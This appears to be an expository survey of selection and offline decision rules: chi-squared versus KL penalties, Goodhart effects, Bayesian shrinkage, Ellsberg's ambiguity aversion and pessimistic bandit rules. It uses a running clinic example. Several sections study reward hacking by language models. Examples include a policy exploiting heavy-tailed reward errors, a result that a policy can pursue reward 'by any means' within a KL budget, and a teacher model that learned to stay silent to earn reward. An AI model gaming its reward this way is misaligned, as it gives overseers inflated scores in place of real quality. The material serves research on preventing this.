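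### Selecting answers with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared best-of-N with a method that penalises chi-squared divergence. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error, and let C be the value of 1 + χ² for the good policy one hopes to match. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the regret of best-of-N is

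C/N + ε√N.

Drawing more samples shrinks C/N, because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but it also raises the chance of picking an answer that the reward model overrates. The best N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues proved that no selection method can guarantee a regret below a constant times ε√C. For C = 20 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 0.13 for best-of-N and 0.045 for the best possible method.

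Their own method reaches that limit, up to a constant factor. It subtracts β/2 times χ² from the expected score, and the optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that scores below λ is never chosen, and above λ the multiplier rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is at most 11, whereas a KL penalty at the same β can multiply a rare answer's probability by nearly e¹⁰, or 22,000. For the clinic at β = 0.05, the chi-squared penalty gives drug B to 26% of patients instead of 94%.

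The method draws N answers, estimates λ from their scores, and accepts an answer with probability proportional to its multiplier. In best-of-N, N controls both computation and caution. In this method, N controls only computation and β controls caution, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. But the ideal β is about ε/√C, and developers may not know ε or C.

The experiments only partly support the theory. Huang and colleagues had the language model Phi-3-Mini answer questions from three sets, using four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. The chi-squared method did better in eight of the twelve combinations of question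 set and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the differences were small because every answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as any method.

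Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that such constraints also penalise good but unusual answers. They propose a separate penalty for each answer instead.

### When the score only correlates with the true reward

A developer may know that a score tracks the true reward without knowing how large its errors are. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore derived a guarantee from the correlation c between score and true reward under the reference policy. Suppose a new policy raises the average score by g standard deviations. Their theorem implies that the true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's whenever

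g ≥ √((1 − c²)χ²).

If scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations, and the guarantee holds for any correlation above 0.42. Best-of-100 raises it by 2.51, but χ² grows so much that the guarantee requires a correlation above 0.93.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a similar penalty from an adversary, who can choose any true reward function with correlation c. In standard deviations of the true reward, the lowest gain the adversary can force is

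cg − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − g²).

The policy's departure from the reference splits into a part that follows the score, of size g, and a remainder of size √(χ² − g²). The adversary exploits the remainder by giving low true rewards to actions the policy has made more common than their scores alone would explain. A penalty on the divergence between policies can therefore also be a worst case over models of the true reward.

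When decisions follow one another, a policy can stay close to the reference policy's actions and still lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a score that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time kept the actions close to the reference policy, but over many steps the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, while a KL penalty on how often the program reached each combination of state and action gave −48.9. A chi-squared penalty on the same combinations gave −47.6, so most of the improvement came from including states in the penalty rather than from switching to chi-squared.

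The difference between the two penalties was also small in their language-model test, where a larger reward model stood in for true quality. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. A KL penalty gave the best result in a pandemic simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, a choice that requires observing the true reward.

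### Errors with heavy tails

An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with such errors a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high estimated reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays as close to zero as you like. Yet its true reward can stay almost the same as the reference policy's.

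Suppose the error in the estimated reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Another policy can copy the reference policy except that it raises the chance of an error above 10,000 to one in a thousand. This adds about 15 to the average estimated reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. In both cases the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so developers would see the score rise a lot while the answers hardly improved.

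A chi-squared penalty prevents this trick, since the policy with a divergence of 0.02 has a χ² of about a million. But the penalty relies on the root-mean-square error being finite, and for some heavy-tailed distributions that error is infinite.

KL control can work when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail if the error depends on quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1 but is zero for all others. Nearly all the highest scores then go to answers with quality below 1, even though the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality.

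To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. If a model gave the best example 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The heavy-tailed failure therefore looks unlikely for those two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Since over-optimisation also happens with light-tailed scores, they think the usual cause is that errors depend on quality.

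### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

Developers often have only an imitation of the policy they trust. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

Suppose a nurse never gives ten times the normal dose. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule out the tenfold dose and might give it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitator, giving the tenfold dose 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the nurse. Training makes the nurse's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty makes the policy's divergence from the imitator small, but neither limits the policy's divergence from the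 nurse.

Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is an altered version in which they start pursuing the reward by any means once some new event happens. Both versions predict the same behaviour until that event, so no data from before it can distinguish them. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the altered version keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that pursues the reward by any means after the event has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 13.9, however long it continues.

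More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this number falls extremely slowly. A chi-squared penalty would be much stricter, since 1 + χ² could reach about a million for the same policy. But it would penalise a good response to the new event just as heavily, because it depends only on the probability the imitator assigns to the behaviour.

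They looked for a milder version of this effect in a real model. A program played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its reference policy was Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, and the program had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. When both sides were silent, it earned a neutral reward of 0.5 each time. After a few empty replies, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used very little of the KL budget. A language model that compared transcripts rated the original model's teaching above the silent teacher's 89% of the time.

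A total divergence of 10 is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average divergence per word didn't prevent them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the simplicity of silence didn't come from its being the best way to earn reward. But it does show a policy switching, within its divergence budget, to behaviour that people would rarely show.

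The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the truth is among those hypotheses, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and building one would require the kind of uncertainty estimate that staying close to recorded behaviour was meant to avoid.

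### A claim that closeness backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that staying closer to a reference policy in offline training made later over-optimisation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three penalty strengths, β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version on newly generated answers to increase the average score from three small reward models. They measured over-optimisation by adding up the gap between that score and accuracy on school mathematics problems over the course of this further training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively.

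This is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues describe the increase as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but three results in random order would be increasing one time in six. They acknowledge that three settings can't establish the shape of the relationship.

The gap is also an unstable measure. It divides the score and the accuracy by their starting values, so a starting value near zero produces enormous numbers, and at the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million. The cumulative figure ignores negative values, even though the gap was negative for most of the training, so the 31.1 at the lowest β leaves out the largest movement in the experiment.

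Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's choices are. They argue that a higher β makes answers less varied, which leaves more errors for the later training to exploit. But before that training, entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and during it the version with the highest β became slightly more varied. They also set out to prove that entropy falls as β rises, but the last line of their proof appears to show that it rises. Even that conclusion leaves out a term for the reference policy, and holds in general only if the reference policy treats all answers as equally likely. At the clinic, raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces drug B's share from 45% to 5%, which lowers entropy, but the same change would raise entropy if the reference policy had chosen each drug half the time.

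The three versions also differed in the later training, because Sahoo and colleagues scaled its penalty in proportion to the same β. Even if the increase is real, the experiment can't show whether the offline training caused it. A clearer test would keep the later penalty fixed, repeat each setting several times and compare the changes in accuracy directly.

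## The case for expected value and low regret

Penalising uncertainty and staying close to recorded behaviour both give up some average reward for safety. Supporters of expected value see no need for this. They think the greedy rule fails because people apply it to raw averages, so they would correct the averages first and then choose the action with the highest one.

### Shrinking the estimates

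Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse by assigning a prior distribution to the options' true values and modelling how accurate each estimate is. They combine the two using Bayes' theorem, which gives each option a posterior mean between its recorded average and the prior mean. They call this disciplined scepticism because estimates based on less data move further towards the prior mean.

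The clinic's statistician assumed that she knew next to nothing beforehand, so her posterior means were simply the recorded averages. Suppose she now learns that the true averages of drugs for this condition centre on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between drugs. Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, gives the standard formula for normal scores with a standard deviation of 1:

posterior mean = (n × recorded average + λ × prior mean) / (n + λ).

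Here n is the number of patients, and λ = 4 is one divided by the prior variance. The prior therefore has the same weight as four extra patients who averaged 0.5. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + λ).

| Drug | Patients | Recorded average | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| B | 4 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

B's estimate falls by 0.4 and A's hardly moves, so the greedy rule now picks A without a penalty. Shrinkage also raises low estimates, which a penalty never does. If a drug's four patients averaged 0.1, its estimate would rise to 0.3. The choice of A depends on the prior, and the rule would still pick B if the prior mean were above 0.675.

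Organisations that run many experiments can use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the experiments themselves. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed a version at Meta for experiments that staff had selected for launch. It sets the degree of shrinkage separately for each experiment, which makes a poor overall prior less damaging. In simulations and on Meta's experiments, it reduced bias more than existing methods did.

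### Why a correct posterior needs no penalty

If the posterior is correct, an action's expected true value given the data is its posterior mean. This also holds for the action the decision-maker chooses, because her choice depends only on the data and so adds no information about the true values. The chosen action's posterior mean is therefore right on average, however many options she compared, and its LCB is too low by κσ on average.

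No rule does better on average than choosing the action with the highest posterior mean, since every other action has an equal or lower mean. If the clinic's original posteriors are right, with means of 1.0 and 1.3, an LCB rule with κ = 1 loses an average of 0.3 per patient by choosing the treatment with the lower mean.

The same choice minimises expected regret. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) points out that the value of the best action doesn't depend on the action chosen, so lowering expected regret means raising expected reward. The clinic's expected regret is 0.09 for B and 0.39 for A.

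Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, therefore say that the choice between greedy and pessimistic rules depends on how success is measured. They judge a method by its average performance over many problems drawn from the prior, which favours the greedy rule. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) checked this in simulation, and the greedy rule did better on average than a pessimistic one. The pessimistic rule's penalty was large, because its formula gives κ = 4.9 for ten features and δ = 0.1. The simulated problems also came from the prior that the learner used, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how well either rule performs when the prior is wrong.

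Correcting an estimate doesn't necessarily improve the choice. In the *Valuing Winners* simulations, the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed, even where other methods gave better forecasts.

### When the prior or the model is wrong

The pessimist replies that posteriors are seldom correct in practice. Grünwald writes that people nearly always use convenient priors, "for lack of time, computational power or imagination", and often combine them with a model that may be wrong. The posterior can then be overconfident in a way that can't be detected from the posterior alone, and decisions based on it turn out much worse than it predicts.

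In the example with nine rare drugs, the greedy rule's error rate depends heavily on the prior. Without shrinkage, the rule picks one of these inferior drugs instead of A more than three times in four. With a prior mean of 0.5, the rare drugs' true average, and a standard deviation of 0.5, that falls to about one in four. If the statistician sets the prior mean at 1.0, it rises back to about three in four. Adding a penalty with κ = 2 while keeping this bad prior cuts it to about one in fifty.

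The penalty helps because a wrong prior does the most damage where there is little data, which is also where the posterior standard deviation is largest. In the formula above, raising the prior mean by e raises the posterior mean by eλσ². Subtracting a multiple of the variance is therefore the same as using a lower prior mean, provided that the options share a normal prior and their outcomes have equal variance. Part of the dispute is thus about how sceptical the prior should be. The KL-penalised worst case subtracts σ²/(2β), so it makes the same choices as the greedy rule with a prior mean lower by 1/(2βλ), which is 0.31 at β = 0.4 and λ = 4.

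A sceptical prior is no better than a penalty at correcting a wrong model. If the patients on B were unusually healthy, more records from similar patients would shrink both the penalty and the prior's influence without reducing the error.

Grünwald proposes replacing the posterior with an "e-posterior", whose guarantees hold whatever the prior. Each possible true average is given a ratio, which is the probability of the data under the whole prior divided by the probability of the data under that average. At the true average, this ratio has a mean of 1 over repeated datasets, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The set of averages with ratios below 20 therefore contains the true average at least 95% of the time.

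Suppose the statistician is far too sure that B's average is near 0.5 and gives it a prior standard deviation of only 0.1. After four patients averaging 1.3, her posterior puts 95% of its probability between 0.34 and 0.72. If B's true average is 1.3, that range misses it by a wide margin. The ratio method's range, from −0.16 to 2.76, includes 1.3 but is too wide to be much help. In Grünwald's words, a bad prior makes the bounds "loose rather than wrong". The guarantee still assumes that the model of individual outcomes is right, so it doesn't protect against unusually healthy patients.

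### Ellsberg's urn

Some people would avoid B even if they thought the posterior was reasonable, because they dislike acting on probabilities that rest on so little evidence. The standard case for treating this dislike as rational is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays 10 if the ball has a winning colour.

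| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Worst-case expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg argued that a rational person may prefer black to red, and also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse. Both choices favour the bet with known odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule allows them, as the worst-case column shows, and so can the KL worst case behind the LCB rule.

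Together the two choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom in Leonard Savage's foundation for expected utility. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount shouldn't affect which one you prefer. The bets on black and on red both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to 10 on both turns them into the other pair of bets, and the preference reverses.

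### What goes wrong when news arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices stop looking reasonable once decisions have more than one step. Suppose a woman will win 10 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise has to bet on black or red after hearing that it isn't yellow. Beforehand, she follows the maxmin rule and plans to bet on red, since red-or-yellow has the better worst case. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black lies between 1/3 and 1. The worst-case payoff is now 3.33 for black and 0 for red, so she switches to black. She ends up with the black-or-yellow bet, which she had ranked lower.

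If she doesn't foresee the switch, she may pay a small fee for the chance to carry out her plan. She then ends up with black-or-yellow, which she could have had without paying the fee. If she does foresee the switch, she will prefer to commit to red without hearing whether the ball is yellow. Under the maxmin rule she would pay up to 3.33 to avoid this free information.

She might instead keep to her plan, but then money she has already spent affects her choices. Suppose the payment on yellow starts at 0, and she can raise it to 10 for a fee of 3. She pays, because betting on red or yellow has a worst-case expected payoff of 3.67 after the fee, compared with 3.33 for black alone. When the ball turns out not to be yellow, she bets on red. If the fee had been 3.50, she would have declined it and bet on black in the same situation. The fee changes her bet even though it doesn't affect which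 colour will win.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit that serves them well when somebody else can rig the odds. People are sensible to distrust a bet on red if the person offering it also filled the urn. Likewise, the clinic would have good reason to distrust B's record if a salesman had picked the four patients.

### Replies from defenders of ambiguity aversion

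Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these examples show trade-offs rather than irrationality. Under expected utility, people facing a sequence of decisions carry out their plans, and their choice at each step depends only on what can still happen. Together, these two attractive properties are equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus Savage's rule for updating preferences. Anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices therefore has to weaken at least one of the two properties, and defenders of those choices disagree about which.

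Siniscalchi keeps the second property and gives up the first. On this view, someone who refuses free information still sees positive value in it, but weighs that value against losing the ability to commit to red. Other defenders let past plans influence later choices, or restrict the kinds of ambiguity aversion they allow. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that failing to foresee one's own switch is irrational, because it can leave a person worse off whatever colour comes up.

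This reply shows that ambiguity aversion can be coherent, but not that a clinic should be ambiguity-averse. Both sides say this literature treats ambiguity aversion as a matter of taste, and a doctor's taste for known odds is a weak reason to give patients a drug with a lower expected benefit. The objections about news are less serious for someone who chooses once from a fixed record than for someone who will revise the choice as results come in.

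### Reward at risk and regret at risk

Even someone who wants protection from bad outcomes can prefer B. Petrik and colleagues measure bad outcomes by the value-at-risk of regret, the level that regret stays at or below with posterior probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this is the 95th percentile of regret. The table uses the clinic's original posteriors.

| Measure | Drug A | Drug B | Better choice |
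| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |
| 5th percentile of reward | 0.84 | 0.48 | A |
| Expected regret | 0.39 | 0.09 | B |
| 95th percentile of regret | 1.14 | 0.54 | B |

The reward percentiles are 1.645 standard deviations below the means, so ranking by them is the LCB rule with κ = 1.645. The regret percentiles depend on the difference between the drugs' true averages, B's minus A's, which has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.51. If the clinic chooses A, its regret is the amount by which B is better, and the 95th percentile of that regret is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.51, or 1.14. If it chooses B, the 95th percentile is 0.54.

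Petrik and colleagues concede that the LCB rule is right for someone who wants a high reward with high confidence. They object to using it to limit regret. Low uncertainty limits an action's upside as well as its downside, so choosing such an action can mean missing out on a much better one.

With two options, A and B, and normal posteriors, the option with the higher mean always has the lower expected regret, and its regret is never higher at any given percentile, whatever the standard deviations are. A's advantage over B is B's advantage over A with the sign reversed, so both have the same spread and only the means can favour one option.

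The disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. Reward at risk uses a fixed level, and regret uses the best drug in hindsight. If A is the clinic's current treatment, it is also natural to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the clinic had stayed with A. By that comparison, choosing A risks nothing, while B has a 5% chance of leaving patients worse off by more than 0.54. A hospital that answers for harm from new treatments but not for missed improvements would choose A, while someone who counts both as the same kind of loss would choose B.

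### A bandit that defeats the LCB rule

Petrik and colleagues construct a bandit where the LCB rule leads to high regret. One arm is certain to be worth 0. The others have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation σ and mean κσ, where κ is the number of standard deviations the rule subtracts from the mean. Every arm's LCB is then 0, and they assume the rule breaks the tie in favour of the certain arm.

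Suppose κ = 2 and there are five drugs. One is certain to score 0, and the other four are uncertain, each with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each uncertain drug has a 97.7% chance of beating the certain one, but the LCB rule still picks the certain drug. The 90th percentile of its regret is 1.97, compared with 1.23 for the greedy rule, which picks one of the uncertain drugs.

For k arms, Petrik and colleagues prove a lower bound on the LCB rule's regret and an upper bound on the greedy rule's:

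LCB regret ≥ (κ + κₗ)σ,  greedy regret ≤ √2 κᵤσ.

Here κᵤ is √(2 log(k/δ)), and κₗ is a similar but smaller quantity that also grows slowly with the number of arms. The LCB rule can do better than the greedy rule only if κ is at most √2 κᵤ − κₗ. At δ = 0.1, this limit is about 2.2 for five arms and 2.5 for fifty. The paper states a different limit, √2 κᵤ/κₗ − 1, which doesn't follow from the two bounds. It gives 1.3 for five arms and 1.0 for fifty.

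The mistake doesn't show that the LCB rule is better, because both bounds are loose. Calculating the percentiles directly shows that the greedy rule has lower regret in this bandit once κ exceeds about 0.5 for five arms or 0.8 for fifty. Nearly all standard ways of setting κ give higher values.

This is consistent with the theorem that the LCB rule's regret is at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. Here every uncertain arm scores 0, so if one of them is best, the rule underestimates it by its whole true value. The regret equals that value, which can be large because all the promising arms are uncertain. The bandit is also tailored to the chosen κ, much as Rashidinejad and colleagues tailored theirs to make the greedy rule fail. Neither example shows how often such problems arise.

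### Simulations against FlatOPO

Petrik and colleagues also used simulations to compare their method with FlatOPO, an LCB algorithm from *Multi-Task Off-Policy Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2022), which Ghavamzadeh co-wrote. FlatOPO sets κ to √(5d log(1/δ)), where d is the number of unknown parameters. The simulations included problems with 5 and 50 arms, each with its own unknown average, and others in which four features described 10, 50 or 100 arms. They used δ = 0.1 and averaged the results over 100 runs.

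The greedy rule had much lower regret than FlatOPO. That result alone is weak evidence against the LCB rule in general, because FlatOPO's κ is larger than necessary. It is 7.6 with five parameters and 24 with fifty, while 3.0 and 7.9 are enough for a bound based on the chi-squared quantile, which covers every direction at once. But Petrik and colleagues also tried other values of κ and found none at which FlatOPO beat the greedy rule.

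These results support the greedy rule when the prior is right and performance is measured by regret. The simulations drew the true rewards from the same prior that the algorithms used, and calculated regret from the resulting posterior. They therefore did not test the pessimist's main worry, which is a prior that overestimates the rewards of rarely tried arms. Such a prior would bias the greedy rule towards those arms, and would also distort the regret calculated from the posterior.

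### Why randomising can reduce regret

Petrik and colleagues' own algorithm, BRMOB, did best in the simulations. It can randomise between several actions to hedge, rather than to gather information as online learners do.

Suppose the clinic gives B to a random 75% of patients and A to the rest. If B is better, the clinic loses a quarter of the difference per patient on average, because a quarter of patients get A. If A is better, it loses three quarters of the difference. The 95th percentile of regret falls from 0.54 with B alone to 0.42.

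BRMOB finds such a mixture by minimising an upper bound on the regret percentile. For each action, it bounds how far the mixture could fall short of that action, dividing the allowed probability of error δ among the actions. It then picks the mixture whose largest bound is smallest. The basic version divides δ equally and would give B to 65% of patients, with a regret percentile of about 0.45. Optional steps divide δ unequally to tighten the bound. BRMOB's guarantee on how fast regret falls as data accumulates assumes that the data covers every action, which the LCB rule's guarantee doesn't require.

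When there are more than two options, the action with the highest mean can also be a poor choice for limiting regret, because another action may hedge between the others. Suppose one treatment is certain to have no effect. A full dose of a new drug has a mean effect of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 2, and a half dose always has exactly half the effect of a full one. The treatment with no effect has the highest mean of the three, but its 95th percentile of regret is 3.27, compared with 1.96 for the half dose. The half dose's regret is lower on this measure because it is always half the difference between the effects of the other two options.

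Randomising so that 75% of patients receive B lowers the clinic's expected reward from 1.30 to 1.225 and raises its expected regret from 0.09 to 0.16. It also protects only the average over patients, because each patient still receives one drug or the other, and those given the worse one lose the full difference between the two.

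## Whether the data contains a good option

The guarantee for the LCB rule is useful only if the data covers a good action well. In the bandit that Petrik and colleagues used to criticise the rule, every promising arm was uncertain. Pessimists and their critics can therefore both be right about different datasets, since penalising uncertainty helps when a good option is well recorded but loses reward when the good options have rarely been tried.

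### Pessimism, optimism and the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules as members of one family. Each rule gives an arm with n records the score

recorded average + α/√n

and picks the arm with the highest score. In the clinic's example, 1/√n is the posterior standard deviation, so a negative α gives the LCB rule with κ = −α, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. A positive α gives an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, the kind of optimistic rule that online learners use.

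Xiao and colleagues proved that all these rules have nearly the same worst-case regret, as long as α is between −β and β. Here β = √(2 log(k/δ)), where k is the number of arms and δ is a small probability of failure. With high probability, every recorded average is within β/√n of the true average. The rule moves the score by at most β/√n more, so no score is off by more than 2β/√n. By the three-term split, regret therefore can't exceed 4β/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records of the least-recorded arm. They also proved that no rule can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√n_min, so apart from a logarithmic factor, the sign of α makes no difference to worst-case regret.

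This analysis takes the number of records per arm as given and allows any arm to be the best. In the clinic n_min is 4, so the worst case would stay on the order of 0.5 even with a million more records of drug A, because B might be the better drug. Rashidinejad and colleagues' theorem in support of the LCB rule instead assumes that at least a certain share of the records come from the best arm.

The rules behave very differently on individual problems. Suppose drug A has 100 records, drug B has four, and one of them is truly better by 0.4. With κ = 2, the LCB rule picks B only if B's recorded average is at least 0.8 higher than A's. The UCB rule with a bonus of the same size picks B unless B's recorded average is at least 0.8 lower. The table gives the average regret over possible datasets.

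| Rule | B worse by 0.4 | B better by 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LCB | 0.004 | 0.31 |
| Greedy | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| UCB | 0.31 | 0.004 |

### No rule is best on every problem

Some online bandit algorithms do about as well on every problem, in the long run, as any sensible algorithm could. Xiao and colleagues proved that no offline rule can do this. They compared a rule's regret on each problem with the lowest regret there of any rule whose worst case is close to optimal.

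The proof uses two arms and rules that favour one of them, for example by picking arm 1 unless arm 2's average is higher by some margin. A moderate margin hardly affects the worst case, but it makes the rule much better when the favoured arm is the better one. The proof then compares two problems, one where arm 1 is better and one where arm 2 is better by the same amount. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best test between two hypotheses, implies that no rule has a lower maximum regret over this pair than the greedy rule. So every rule does at least as badly as the greedy rule on one of the two problems, and a rule that favoured the better arm would do far better on that problem.

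If m is the margin measured in units of 1/√n_min, the ratio between the two regrets is at least

n_min/(n_min + 4) × exp(m²/4 + m√n_min/4).

For m = 1 this is about 15 when n_min is 100 and about 190 when it is 400, and it grows without limit.

The regrets behind these ratios are tiny, even at fifteen times the ideal. The arms in the proof differ by at least 0.5, so with 100 or more records of each, the greedy rule picks the wrong one less than once in a million times. The theorem rules out one formal definition of an optimal rule, but the clinic's table is a better guide to how much harm the wrong rule does in practice.

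### How often pessimism wins

Xiao and colleagues also derived bounds for individual problems, which show what each rule needs from the data.

| Rule | What the data must contain for low regret |
| --- | --- |
| LCB | many records of one good arm |
| UCB | many records of every arm that is worse than some good arm |
| Greedy | many records of one good arm and of every arm worse than it |

The LCB rule picks an arm that the data shows to be good, while the UCB rule discards the arms that the data shows to be bad and picks from the rest. It is usually easier for the data to show one good arm than to rule out the bad ones. Suppose m of the k arms, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each. Then the LCB rule has a lower bound than the UCB rule unless the m well-recorded arms are exactly the m worst. With ten arms, five of them well recorded, only one of the 252 possible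 sets consists of the five worst. For any m, the LCB rule has the lower bound with probability at least 1 − 1/k, and the same holds against the greedy rule. With two arms, the guaranteed probability is only one half.

The result compares upper limits on regret, so the actual regrets could rank differently. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations, the first set with 100 arms whose true averages were spaced evenly from 1 down to 0.01. The LCB rule had the lowest regret when either the best arm or the tenth-best supplied 30% of the data and the other 99 shared the rest equally. The UCB rule had the lowest regret when the best arm, or the ten best, supplied only a tiny share of the data.

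The next experiment used two arms with unequal numbers of records, such as 100 and 10, and varied the difference between their true averages from −1 to 1. The LCB and UCB rules were each best for half of the differences. The last experiment used 100 records for each arm in a random half or quarter of the arms. As the number of arms grew, the proportion of problems where the LCB rule was best quickly approached 1.

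These simulations confirm that the actual regrets follow the bounds, but they choose the well-recorded arms at random, which people rarely do. Doctors prescribe drugs they believe in, so their records are more likely to include a good drug than records of randomly chosen drugs would be. But if a hospital has used only old drugs because the new ones were expensive, its records may well cover exactly the worst options, so the one-in-252 figure doesn't apply to it.

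### A criterion that favours pessimism

Neither the worst case nor the problem-by-problem comparison justifies the LCB rule, so Xiao and colleagues proposed a third measure. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when you already know which arm is best. That difficulty is about 1/√n*, where n* is the number of records of the best arm.

The LCB rule is nearly optimal on this measure, because its regret is at most the difficulty times a factor that grows very slowly with the amount of data. For the greedy and UCB rules, the ratio of regret to difficulty has no upper limit. Suppose the best arm has more and more records, while an arm that is worse by 0.1 has just one. The greedy rule then picks the worse arm about 46% of the time, so its regret never falls below about 0.046. But the difficulty falls to 0.01 with 10,000 records of the best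 arm and to 0.001 with a million.

This justifies the LCB rule only for someone who accepts the weighting. Dividing by the difficulty makes a high regret count for less when the best arm has few records, which is the situation critics of pessimism worry about. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as characterising when pessimism helps, which is when the data is informative about the value of the best option.

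### Policies that can change course

So far the decision-maker has had to commit to one arm. But a policy can include instructions for reacting to results, such as "give B to the next ten patients, then continue with whichever drug has done better". The clinic can write this policy before treating any of these patients, using only its existing records. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues argued in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) that offline learners should look for such policies.

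A dataset is usually consistent with several possible environments. A Bayesian gives each one a posterior probability and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward across them. This is equivalent to acting in a world where the one hidden fact is which environment is real. Each observation after deployment reveals something about that fact, so the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far. Ghosh and colleagues proved that in some problems, the best policy that ignores this history does far worse than the best one that uses it. Making a policy pessimistic can't close the gap if it still ignores history, because it can't respond to what it observes.

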